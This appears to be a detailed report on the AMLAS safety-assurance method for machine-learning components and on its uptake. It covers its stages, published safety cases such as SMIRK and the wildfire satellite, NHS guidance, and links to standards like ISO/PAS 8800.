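# The use of AMLAS, a safety-case method for machine learning, in industry and standards since 2021

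## What AMLAS requires and how its use can be judged

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a free method from the University of York for arguing, with evidence, that a machine-learning (ML) component is safe enough for its role in a larger system. An ML component gets its behaviour from training data instead of hand-written rules. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car and the software that flags suspicious regions in a medical scan. Engineers normally check safety-critical software against a detailed specification, but nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, so developers supply thousands of labelled pictures instead. AMLAS sets out what developers should do and record at each step of development, so that an outsider can judge the result.

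### Authors and dates

Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli published the method in February 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. All six worked in the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which was funded by the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation.

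AMLAS grew out of work led by Picardi. In 2019 Picardi and three colleagues sketched a safety argument for software that helps to diagnose retinal disease. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) refined it into reusable templates and added a five-stage process for producing the evidence, but left most of the deployment stage to future research. Paterson presented this work at the SafeAI workshop in New York in February 2020, which was the first presentation of AMLAS according to the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). Picardi, the lead author of the 2020 paper, also co-wrote the 2021 guidance and the later journal paper, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which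 restated the method with a revised last stage and a worked example about stop signs.

York's current web page on the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives the launch year as 2022, but AMLAS was launched in 2021. The error probably comes from three announcements York made in 2022. *New assuring autonomy guidance website launched* (February) announced an interactive web version, *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* (March) presented AMLAS to the general public as new, and *AAIP launches AMLAS tool to support use of leading methodology* (May) announced a free software tool that runs in Microsoft Visio.

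### Safety cases and argument patterns

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations in nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. Engineers usually draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram language. A GSN diagram starts with a claim at the top and breaks it into smaller claims until each branch ends in a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Boxes at the side give the context in which a claim is meant to hold, the assumptions behind it and the justification for how it is broken down.

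An argument pattern is a diagram of this kind with blanks in it. The top claim in AMLAS, for example, is that "{ML component}" satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment, and the user replaces the words in curly brackets with the component's name. Patterns save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous, and the explicit blanks are meant to make the user think about the fit. A filled-in pattern also depends on the quality of its supporting documents, so AMLAS pairs each pattern with a list of activities and artefacts, the AMLAS term for the documents, data sets and logs used as inputs or evidence. In the 2021 text, the word "shall" marks what is compulsory.

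AMLAS covers only the ML component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. Its top diagram includes the assumption that somebody else has worked these out correctly. If a vehicle's hazard analysis missed something, a team could follow AMLAS fully and still produce a sound argument for the wrong requirements. The method is also written mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed.

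### From a missed stop sign to a number

AMLAS has six stages. The first, scoping, defines what the machine learning component must do for the system to be safe, and under what conditions. It produces descriptions of the system, its environment and the component, and a list of safety requirements written without reference to machine learning.

Paterson and colleagues work this through for a self-driving car that has to spot stop signs with a camera. They begin with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many successive frames, so the car gets several chances, and the frame rate and the decision software together fix how many of those frames the detector has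 to get right. Top speed and worst-case braking fix how far away the sign may be. Out of this come three demands:

- The detector must correctly detect a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres.
- It must report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames.
- It must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The example is illustrative and not based on a real car. The paper lists the considerations but not the calculations that would produce the figures of 95% and 80 metres.

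The second stage, requirements, translates these demands into terms that apply to the model. An object detector takes in an image and outputs labelled boxes, with no measure of metres or braking, so Paterson and colleagues restate the three demands as a single requirement that the model's mean average precision in detecting a stop sign be no less than 0.90. A second requirement is that the model meet this figure across stated conditions. Rain and fog each range from none through low and medium to high, and glare is either absent or comes at an angle of 0, 30 or 60. Ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs have their own ranges. The ranges make 1,728 combinations, some of which will never occur on a road. The stage produces the ML safety requirements and a record of how the team validated them, usually through expert review or simulation.

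### Why the 0.90 needs its own argument

It is tempting to read 0.90 as the 95% with some slack taken off. But the two numbers measure different things.

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Whether a report counts as right depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. Average precision summarises precision and recall for one type of object over all the detector's confidence settings. *EPSM* (2025), a proposal for a safety-specific metric, defines mean average precision as the mean of average precision over all types.

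None of this refers to the 80 metres. In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 images with one stop sign each, and 200 of the signs are within 80 metres. A detector that finds every sign beyond 80 metres, raises no false alarms and misses 50 of the nearer ones has an average precision of about 0.95, above the required 0.90. Yet it detects only 75% of the signs within 80 metres, when the safety requirement was 95%. Average precision is also calculated over many confidence settings, but the car will use only one.

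The 1.2-metre limit has a similar problem. Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate distances from the video images and to show that a box overlap poor enough to break the precision limit also breaks the distance limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres off also fails the overlap test. Otherwise a model could pass the test and still put signs on the wrong road.

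Hawkins and colleagues explained in 2021 that a team usually can't measure risk directly on a model, so it has to translate risk into something measurable, and the translation can go wrong. For example, a simple error count treats misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 the same as misreading it as 70, though the first is less serious. The requirements pattern therefore has a separate branch for the claim that the model requirements are a valid development of the original ones, regardless of whether the model meets them.

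People outside York have noticed the same gap. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), who works at NASA's Ames Research Center for the contractor KBR, observes that the relation between safety objectives and model metrics in aviation is often unclear. Pai uses the example of an aircraft system that must detect No Entry signs while taxiing. The component's probability of failure must be at most 4 in 10,000 per flight, and Pai halves this limit to allow for an average of two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. The camera delivers twelve images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign once enough of the twelve contain a detection. From these figures one can work back to a tolerable chance of missing the sign in a single image, a kind of calculation that the stop-sign example leaves out.

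*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much judgement remains even when safety requirements are calculated. Three of the six AMLAS authors took part, and the paper acknowledges that AMLAS gives only high-level guidance on defining these requirements. The study concerns a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. The top requirement allows less than one failure in 100 million hours. From this the team derived a limit on errors in the car's estimate of its position (0.66 metres, for no more than 143 consecutive frames), and then a required accuracy for the lane detector. A conservative model of how errors persist from frame to frame gave an accuracy of 0.973, but the team chose 0.889 after weighing other safeguards in the design and the results of offline validation. That lets the detector fail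 on about 11% of frames instead of 2.7%, four times as often. The choice may well be defensible, but judging it requires the team's justification as well as the number. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) surveyed the field and found little work that derives such requirements systematically.

### Data, learning, verification, deployment

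In the third stage, data, the team checks whether the examples are good enough to teach and test the required behaviour. It has to set requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, justify them, check the data against them and log how it collected and altered the data. In the stop-sign case, the images come from Germany, so the team must remove signs that UK roads don't have. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. The data are divided into three sets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and the verification data, which the developers never see.

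In the fourth stage, learning, the developers have to show that they had good reasons for the model they built. They keep a development log of their choices and internal test results. Here they choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from a model already used in an autonomous truck. Several candidates meet the requirements, so the team chooses between them by weighing missed signs against false alarms.

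Verification, the fifth stage, checks whether the finished model meets its requirements on inputs that weren't used to build it. The people who gather the verification data are supposed to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. This data is kept from the developers because, according to Hawkins and colleagues, developers who know of a particular failure can always train a model to avoid that one example without fixing the underlying weakness. For the stop signs, the testers combine fog with obscured signs in low light, then increase the fog until mean average precision drops below 0.90. The requirement is met if the car will never encounter fog that thick in normal operation. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests, but it doesn't yet scale to many networks in industrial use, and its results can be hard to interpret. The 2021 guidance points out that knowing a model tolerates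 a change of 0.06 in every pixel is little help in predicting how it will cope with rain. The stage produces the test results, a justification of the verification data, and evidence that the testers were independent.

In the last stage, deployment, the team checks whether the component is still safe on the real hardware and as conditions change. The stop-sign detector has to run on a small computer in the car, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, so the team repeats the verification there and checks the results against the original three requirements. In the 2021 version of AMLAS, the evidence for this stage is a log of erroneous behaviour and tests in realistic operating scenarios. In the 2025 version, it is a log of deployment assumptions, a validation report on the platform, and an integration test plan with its results. Applications from before 2025 follow the older list.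 In both versions, a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

### Grades of uptake

York's page on the method makes three different claims: that industries across the globe have used AMLAS, that new standards reference it, and that safety engineers recommend it. The journal paper says that AMLAS has "supported" guidance in defence, healthcare and automotive, which could mean anything from a companion document to an entry in a reference list. It also matters who applied AMLAS, because an application by its developers shows that the method can be followed, but not that outside teams can follow it. This report therefore distinguishes five grades of uptake.

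1. A full published application takes a component through all six stages and prints the argument, with enough of the evidence for a reader to check it. The safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system is one.
2. A partial published application covers only some of the stages, or reports what a team learned from AMLAS without the completed argument.
3. Use reported only by York rests on York's word or on a testimonial that York prints. On the AMLAS page, for instance, Murray Ireland of the space company Craft Prospect says that the firm is using the method in ongoing work on other autonomous space technologies, beyond a simulated wildfire-monitoring mission.
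4. A supplement or mapping is a document in which another body explains how to use AMLAS in its own field, or lines it up with its own rules. The English health service has a supplement of this kind. It is evidence of institutional interest, and doesn't show that anyone has built a safety case with it.
5. A bare citation mentions AMLAS as a reference or as further reading, and asks nobody to do anything with it.

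## Published safety cases and the claim that AMLAS works in practice

The University of York's page about AMLAS describes it as a robust process, developed with industry, which gives assurance that a system "will perform safely and as expected". Paterson and colleagues, who invented the method, are more cautious in their journal paper. They claim "some evidence of applicability" in various sectors, mostly for supervised learning, and they are still evaluating the method through research case studies. The published safety cases support this more cautious claim much better than the university's.

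### York's list of users

The users York names differ a lot in what they have published. Craft Prospect, a Glasgow space company, has published a full safety case for a simulated satellite mission. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) was written by two of the company's engineers and two York researchers. The paper also reports over 1,000 downloads of the AMLAS guidance, a figure that measures interest more than use.

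York's own project on a robot arm for nuclear decommissioning is at an earlier stage. It adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. York's team has applied the method to the arm's training and deployment and plans a more comprehensive attempt. York describes the work as support for a future safety case.

York also says that the company Luffy AI and unnamed defence organisations use AMLAS, but none of the three papers on its page of example use cases comes from them. Those papers cover the satellite, a system that advises on sepsis treatment, and a Swedish system that brakes for pedestrians.

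### SMIRK, a pedestrian brake in a simulator

The Swedish case is the most useful of the three because outsiders did the work and published nearly everything. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages of AMLAS to the pedestrian detector of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system. The team came from the research institute RISE, Lund University and four engineering firms. They believe theirs is the first complete application of AMLAS without its inventors, though they invited the inventors to give them a workshop.

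SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar picks up an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the image resembles the training data by compressing and then rebuilding it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar things less accurately, so a large error suggests that the image may show something the detector was never trained on. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes this check and a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground.

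The extra check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", or braking hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. The team judged a missed pedestrian to be the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about a car that brakes by itself.

Borg and colleagues chose the easiest operational design domain they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road with clear lane markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The safety case still required all 34 AMLAS artefacts, and the team counts its size among the main findings.

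SMIRK's detector is required to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. The team took that figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in feasibility and system tests that it was adequate for SMIRK. This is a weaker justification than deriving the figure from the hazards.

### What the verification found

Engineers from Infotiv, one of the four firms, led the verification and had no part in developing the model. Their 208,884 simulated images featured a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. Borg and colleagues report these results:

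| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone had twice the permitted rate of false positives. Adding the autoencoder brought the rate within the limit, but within 80 metres it added 2,762 misses while removing 307 false positives, or about nine new misses for each false positive removed. SMIRK still met all four limits, so it passed.

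But 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were images of the construction worker, and all of the extra misses came within 50 metres. The paper doesn't give the number of images of him at that range. If he appeared about as often as the child did, the autoencoder made SMIRK miss him in roughly 8% of those images, compared with a limit of 7% for pedestrians overall. A likely explanation is that he looked unlike anyone in the training data, which had only three human figures, two men and a woman, in casual or office clothes.

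Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group and don't comment on the construction worker. His result doesn't break a numerical limit, because the 7% applies to all pedestrians together. But SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and poor detection is a particular concern for people who work on roads. Readers can find this problem by subtracting figures in the published results, which is a good argument for publishing safety cases.

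The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in every one, including four with the construction worker, but the car hit the pedestrian twice. In one crash the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 metres per second to about 3. In the other the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was doing 16 metres per second and had barely slowed at impact. Oddly, the same brakes took off much more speed over a shorter distance in the first crash, and the paper doesn't explain why.

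Both crashes count as passes, because the safety requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent. AMLAS does not cover whether that requirement is good enough, which is a question for the safety case of the whole car.

### Lessons from SMIRK, and the problem of liability

Some of the team's lessons are about simulated data. A simulator contains only what somebody puts in it, and SMIRK's training images therefore had almost no variety in objects other than pedestrians. The team had to add images of cylinders before the detector could tell people from simple shapes. On a real road, cameras would record many bins, signs and shadows without anyone having to add them. Borg and colleagues regard it as an open question how to write data requirements for such negative examples when the data are synthetic.

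The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what its metrics meant. A predicted box that overlaps too little with the true one counts as a false positive, even if there is a pedestrian inside it. About half of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres were children, and the rest were pyramids. Braking for a child is correct even if the box fits badly, so the 0.21% figure overstates the risk of ghost braking. Without the children, the detector alone would have been very close to the limit. The team recommends internal training on these definitions and uses the term "ghost braking" for the hazard to distinguish it from the metric.

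The SMIRK developers had a good experience with AMLAS. They found it compatible with ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its capabilities are insufficient. They could start using both after some initial prototyping without wasting the earlier work. They did not build a second version of SMIRK without AMLAS, so they can't say what difference AMLAS made.

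Legal concerns can make industrial use of AMLAS harder to measure. Borg and colleagues found their industry partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and warn that legal discussions can stall a research project completely. To get past this, the team removed most traces of which partner had contributed what and added disclaimers that SMIRK is only for simulators. They accept that this weakens the validity of the work.

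If firms are this nervous about a hypothetical car, they are unlikely to publish the safety case for a real one. The shortage of published industrial cases is therefore only weak evidence that industry isn't using AMLAS, though it isn't evidence of use either. The same secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside York to check York's list.

### The wildfire alert

The written safety case for the satellite system, developed with Craft Prospect, is as complete as SMIRK's, but York's own programme funded it and two of AMLAS's inventors, Hawkins and Picardi, took part. The design has eight small satellites that photograph the ground and use an onboard neural network to look for fires in the images. Each satellite can send a text alert of about 5 kilobytes ahead of the images, which average 20 megabytes. The system has not flown. For the deployment stage, Hawkins and colleagues ran the software on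 representative hardware with real satellite images of Oregon.

The two hazards are missing a real fire and sending firefighters out when there is no fire. The requirements include finding 95% of fires and raising no more than 52 false alarms a month.

In the developers' own tests, the model raised no false alarms in 1,000 image tiles. A separate team then collected verification images from five kinds of landscape, with Greater Tokyo as the urban one. Every Tokyo image failed, with large numbers of false detections. This result is probably the best evidence in any of these papers for the AMLAS rule that someone other than the developers should choose the verification data. The developers had already noted that intense heat in towns might be mislabelled as fire in their data, but their own tests didn't expose the problem.

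Urban land was within the scope of the requirements, so the model had failed one of them. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limitation of use. Narrowing the permitted conditions is normal in safety engineering, but the system would need a way to stop the satellites from raising alarms over Oregon's cities, and the paper doesn't describe one.

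The final tests have a bigger problem. The team had planned to check the model's detections against FIRMS, NASA's existing fire-alert service, but the two sets of images were taken too far apart in time. They inspected the detections by eye instead, under three readings of the ambiguous cases:

- On the generous reading there were no misses and no false alarms.
- On the moderate reading there were 4 misses and 27 false alarms.
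- On the critical reading there were 7 misses and 96 false alarms.

Hawkins and colleagues describe the limit of 52 as met on the first two readings and "marginally missed" on the third, although the third count, 96, is almost twice the limit. The limit and the counts are also not directly comparable, because the limit is per month and the counts come from a set of simulated satellite passes. In addition, 52 is the average number of false detections that FIRMS makes in a month across the whole United States, out of about 5,000 fires, while the test covered Oregon. About 1% of FIRMS detections are false. By the paper's percentages, the satellite model was wrong 2.85% of the time on the moderate reading and 9.44% on the critical one, so it matches FIRMS only on the generous reading.

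The model did comfortably meet the requirement to find 95% of fires, on all three readings. The paper gives enough information for a reader to do this arithmetic, as a safety case should.

### Two medical systems

The AI Clinician, trained by reinforcement learning, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia, Gordon and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four clinical hazards, then derived from these a set of unsafe scenarios that the system should avoid. The work used past intensive-care records, not live patients.

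Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages, scoping and requirements, were the hard part. The requirement that a car not hit pedestrians is fairly clear, but in sepsis both the disease and the setting are highly uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers therefore had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment before they could ask how the model might contribute to it.

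In this work, the team changed the model by adding penalties for unsafe behaviour to the reward it learns from. The University of York's blog post on the project, *Rewards and reprimands*, reports that the retrained AI settled on a different treatment strategy that was also appropriate but safer. That is closer to evidence of improved safety than anything in the wildfire paper. However, "safer" here means safer by the definitions the team had written into the training, and finding out whether patients do better would take a clinical trial. This is also a partial application of AMLAS, because the deployment stage was still under way at the time of the post.

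The fourth case concerns a commercial product in real use, Paige Prostate Suite, which marks suspicious areas on images of prostate biopsies and grades any cancer it finds. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), who include staff from York, Oxford and Paige, studied its introduction at three English NHS trusts and based their analysis on one of them. Paterson and colleagues present the study as an application of AMLAS, while Jia and colleagues set out a four-step procedure: map the clinical workflow, identify the hazards, analyse the risks and build the safety case. The software was already trained and had regulatory approval, so the study bears mainly on scoping and deployment.

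Paterson and colleagues say that deployment revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified at the design stage. Their example is a slide on which the software correctly detects cancer but marks only part of the tumour. Jia and colleagues claim less in their own hazard table, which compares eight hazards with the analysis done during development. They class four, including the partly marked tumour, as more refined definitions, and label none as new.

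The table is still useful because it shows a risk that a developer working on the software alone could easily have missed, since it came from the hospital's own systems. The hospital required patients' identities to be removed before slides went to the software, so results could come back attached to the wrong patient. To address this, the pathologist opens each patient's results through a unique link.

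Results from the three trusts came out in July 2026. According to University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), the study, led by Jia's co-author Clare Verrill, provides new evidence that AI can be used safely and effectively in routine diagnosis. The study examined how the software affected pathologists' decisions and the running of the service, so it can't show what the safety case contributed.

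### Whether following AMLAS makes a system safer

Showing that AMLAS improves safety would require comparing it with something else. Two teams could build the same component, one with AMLAS and one with ordinary good testing, and a third could look for dangerous faults in both versions. Or an assessor could plant known flaws in a system and count how many the AMLAS process catches. None of these four studies reports such a comparison. The Tokyo failure and the patient mix-up are real discoveries, but a competent team might have made them with any method that required independent tests and a careful review of the hospital's workflow.

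It is also unclear how easily a safety case can lead to a component being rejected. In both complete cases, the people who set the limits and judged the results had built the system or worked alongside its builders. A hostile assessor could have rejected either component, one over the construction worker and the other over the false alarms, but both teams concluded that the case had been made. Borg and colleagues relied on peer review for outside scrutiny of their argument, but a journal referee has much less at stake than a regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road.

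Paterson and colleagues have further case studies under way, but these won't settle whether AMLAS works in practice. They are meant to give qualitative insight into whether the method is feasible, whether it produces a clear safety case and how that case fits into the safety case for the whole system.

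## Health guidance, standards and the claim that AMLAS needs supplements

The organisations that have written guidance around AMLAS are also mainly concerned with how an AMLAS case fits into the rest of a system's safety work. They consider the method sound, but say a team must combine it with the rules of its own sector and a hazard analysis of the whole system. The English health service has worked out how to do this in the most detail.

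### The NHS Digital review

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the existing practices of two medical AI manufacturers. Manufacturer A's software acts as the second of two readers of a mammogram and helps decide whether to recall the patient. Manufacturer B's software picks out patients at high risk of needing unplanned care, and the company's staff then coach them. The researchers held three one-hour online workshops with each firm and went through questions on every AMLAS stage.

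The review wasn't independent of York. The AAIP, which produced AMLAS, funded it, and Ibrahim Habli, one of the six AMLAS authors, co-wrote it. Shakir Laher, the lead author, was affiliated with both York and NHS Digital, the body that then ran the health service's technology. Three more authors worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator, which are probably the two manufacturers. The paper's sample question is somewhat leading, as it quotes an AMLAS rule about verification and asks whether the firm agrees that it is sensible.

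Neither firm built a safety case with AMLAS for the review. Both said they could follow the method, and Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS is appropriate for healthcare if it comes with supplementary guidance.

The University of York's summary of the result is that AMLAS aligns "closely with actual practice". That is true of the parts of AMLAS that any competent team would do anyway, since both firms split their data, tested their models and discussed trade-offs. But neither firm derived its model's requirements from the hazards of the whole system, set safety requirements for its data or kept a development log for safety purposes. These steps are much of what AMLAS adds to ordinary machine learning practice.

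### Safety inferred from performance

Both firms judged safety mainly by performance metrics. Manufacturer A tracked its recall rate, cancer detection rate, sensitivity and specificity at each hospital site. Manufacturer B wanted its model to miss no extreme events, such as deaths, and to have an "area under the curve" above 0.80. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who goes on to need care than to a random patient who doesn't. Like mean average precision, it covers every possible cut-off score, so a value of 0.80 doesn't determine how many high-risk patients the service will miss at its chosen cut-off.

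Laher and colleagues also warn that a metric may be too general to protect particular kinds of patient. Suppose, as an invented example, that 900 of the cancers in a screening programme are of a common type and 100 are of a rare one. Software that finds 95% of the common type and 40% of the rare type finds 89.5% overall, so it could meet a single target of 85% while missing most of the rare cancers.

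A hazard analysis would instead start from how the software is used in the clinic. For example, a radiologist might defer to the software when it is wrong, which accuracy figures for the software alone do not measure. Manufacturer A partly agreed. It found it hard to separate improved performance from improved safety, but said overall safety also depended on how hospitals deployed the product.

The review reports no divergence from AMLAS at the verification stage, which looks generous. Manufacturer B trained on 75% of its data and held out the other 25%, whereas AMLAS requires a third set that the developers never see. The firm accepted the idea but said that more data might be hard to get. Manufacturer A ran its model on data from each new site and, if necessary, recalibrated it on that site's data. Unless it then tested the recalibrated model on fresh data, it had no independent check of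 the version the hospital would use.

### How the NHS supplement responds

NHS Digital responded with *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited on 2 February 2023, which manufacturers are meant to read alongside AMLAS. It addresses most of the points from the review, but often shows only where a topic belongs in AMLAS, without explaining how to handle it.

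| Point raised in the review | Response in the supplement | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving requirements from hazards | Six hazard-analysis techniques to choose from before scoping begins | How to turn a hazard into a figure for the model |
| Clinicians' roles | Six tasks or artefacts in scoping, requirements, data and deployment | Specific tasks in learning and verification |
| Fairness between patient groups | Attention to bias in the data stage | A specific fairness test in verification |
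| Drift, when live data stop resembling the training data | A requirement set in the requirements stage and met in deployment | How much drift is too much |
| Stages after deployment | Monitoring and modification, both within the deployment stage | How often to check, and when to withdraw a model |
| Automated logs | None | The whole request |

The hazard techniques are probably the most useful addition. In one of them, SHARD, a team follows information through the system and asks what would happen if it were incorrect, early, late or missing. For the mammogram reader, this would raise the possibility that a result arrives after the radiologist has already decided, which no test of the model's accuracy would reveal. Turning a hazard into a numerical requirement remains difficult. NHS Digital tells manufacturers to justify their choice of metric and to balance sensitivity against specificity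 for each clinical use, but gives no method for finding the balance.

The list of tasks for clinicians omits the learning stage, where developers choose between candidate models. In breast screening, that choice can mean trading missed cancers against needless recalls, and few decisions seem to need a clinician more. NHS Digital says that clinicians should take part throughout and that the list isn't prescriptive, but a team could still follow the list and leave this decision to its engineers.

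Fairness is less of a gap than the table suggests. The supplement lists fairness as a property from which a team may need to derive safety requirements, and under AMLAS every ML safety requirement must have at least one verification activity. A team that writes a fairness requirement must therefore test it later. If the team instead treats bias only as a reason to collect better data, it could finish all six stages without comparing the model's errors between patient groups.

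Laher and colleagues wanted to expand post-deployment monitoring and modification into separate stages. NHS Digital kept both in the deployment stage and concentrated on responsibility. It requires the manufacturer and the hospital to agree who monitors the model and who manages changes, and to have a fallback ready. This is sensible, because a manufacturer won't always be on site to notice a decline in the model's performance. NHS Digital's approach doesn't change AMLAS's emphasis on development, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also lists among the method's limits.

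The request for automated logs got no response. Manufacturer B had warned that engineers might see safety as extra work that takes them away from their main job. It suggested that they identify the steps that most affect performance and log only changes to those.

The supplement gives advice to manufacturers who use AMLAS but doesn't require anyone to use it. The duty to produce a clinical safety case comes from two English standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. The versions that Laher and colleagues cite date from 2018, before AMLAS existed, so a manufacturer could satisfy them by another method. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a draft British Standard on validating healthcare AI, BS 30440, also mentions AMLAS, but only as a reference.

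### Where the system requirements come from

In 2022 York's AAIP published SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), a method for producing the system-level requirements that AMLAS takes as given. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes it as an eight-stage process that "sits above" AMLAS. A team using SACE examines the system, its environment and the interactions between everyone and everything there.

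In the stop-sign example, SACE covers figures such as the tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The design then gives the camera's detector part of the task of meeting that limit, and AMLAS applies from that point. Once complete, the detector's safety case becomes one branch of the car's safety case.

The two simulated crashes of SMIRK, the Swedish pedestrian-braking system, have to be assessed at this upper level, because whether braking less than four seconds before a collision is early enough depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how people behave on roads. Borg and colleagues covered this level by combining AMLAS with ISO 21448 instead of York's SACE, so SACE isn't the only way to supply the missing input.

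In 2025 York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy went further with the BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) Argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents it as a whole-system approach that addresses safety at both the technical level and the sociotechnical level, which includes the people and institutions around the technology. AMLAS is one part of this larger safety case, which also covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

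AMLAS can contribute much less to a safety case for a general-purpose model than to one for a pedestrian detector. Its scoping stage depends on a defined task, and people use general-purpose models for tasks that the developers never listed. Most of the argument would have to come from other parts of the BIG Argument.

### A mapping and a biscuit book

York has also pointed to guidance from other bodies as evidence of the method's influence. The links vary a good deal in strength.

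The clearest comparison with AMLAS is in an appendix to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3* (2022). The club is a professional network for safety engineers, and one of its working groups maintains a list of objectives that developers of autonomous systems should meet. The appendix matches the aims of all six AMLAS stages to these objectives. For example, the AMLAS aim of checking whether the data are sufficient corresponds to a club objective that the data should capture the required behaviour.

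This is a mapping, the fourth grade of uptake. The working group used it to check whether the Safety Critical Systems Club's list had overlooked anything, not to promote AMLAS, and concluded that the list covered the topics in AMLAS suitably. The group matched 12 of the 18 AMLAS aims and set aside the other six, which all concern building the safety argument. The club prefers to leave the form of that argument open. The mapping therefore supports the list of topics in AMLAS but does not cover its argument patterns, which are its most distinctive feature.

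The comparison also does not identify which of the club's objectives have no counterpart in AMLAS, though the appendix gives some idea. None of the 12 matches involves the club's objectives for fleets of autonomous systems, updates to a system in service or accident investigation. Some of these objectives plainly concern the whole system, but accident investigators may well need records from the ML component too.

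The link to defence is much weaker. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* is a short guide, or "biscuit book", from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. The web version of December 2021 doesn't mention AMLAS in its text or its seven references, and its "Further reading" section is empty. One of the references is a survey of machine learning assurance by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson. Calinescu and Paterson are also AMLAS authors.

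Some of Dstl's advice is similar to AMLAS. It recommends that an independent team test the most critical algorithms on independent data, and that developers relate what the system needs to how they build the algorithm. But safety engineers held these ideas before AMLAS. Dstl also wrote, ten months after AMLAS came out, that recognised good practice and consensus were "not yet available" for AI. York may have helped with the guide without being credited, but the guide does not cite AMLAS.

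### ISO/PAS 8800 and its worked example

The most important claimed link is to the car industry. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adapts two existing car-safety standards, ISO 26262 (on malfunctions) and ISO 21448, to AI. Its introduction lists the publications it relates to, and AMLAS isn't among them. If AMLAS appears in the bibliography, that would only be a citation.

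The two methods are nevertheless similar in content. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument specific to each project, and one of its annexes gives an example. In the August 2024 draft, ISO titled part of that annex "Assurance argument pattern for supervised machine learning", which would also describe AMLAS. But argument patterns are older than AMLAS, so the similarity doesn't show where the committee got the idea.

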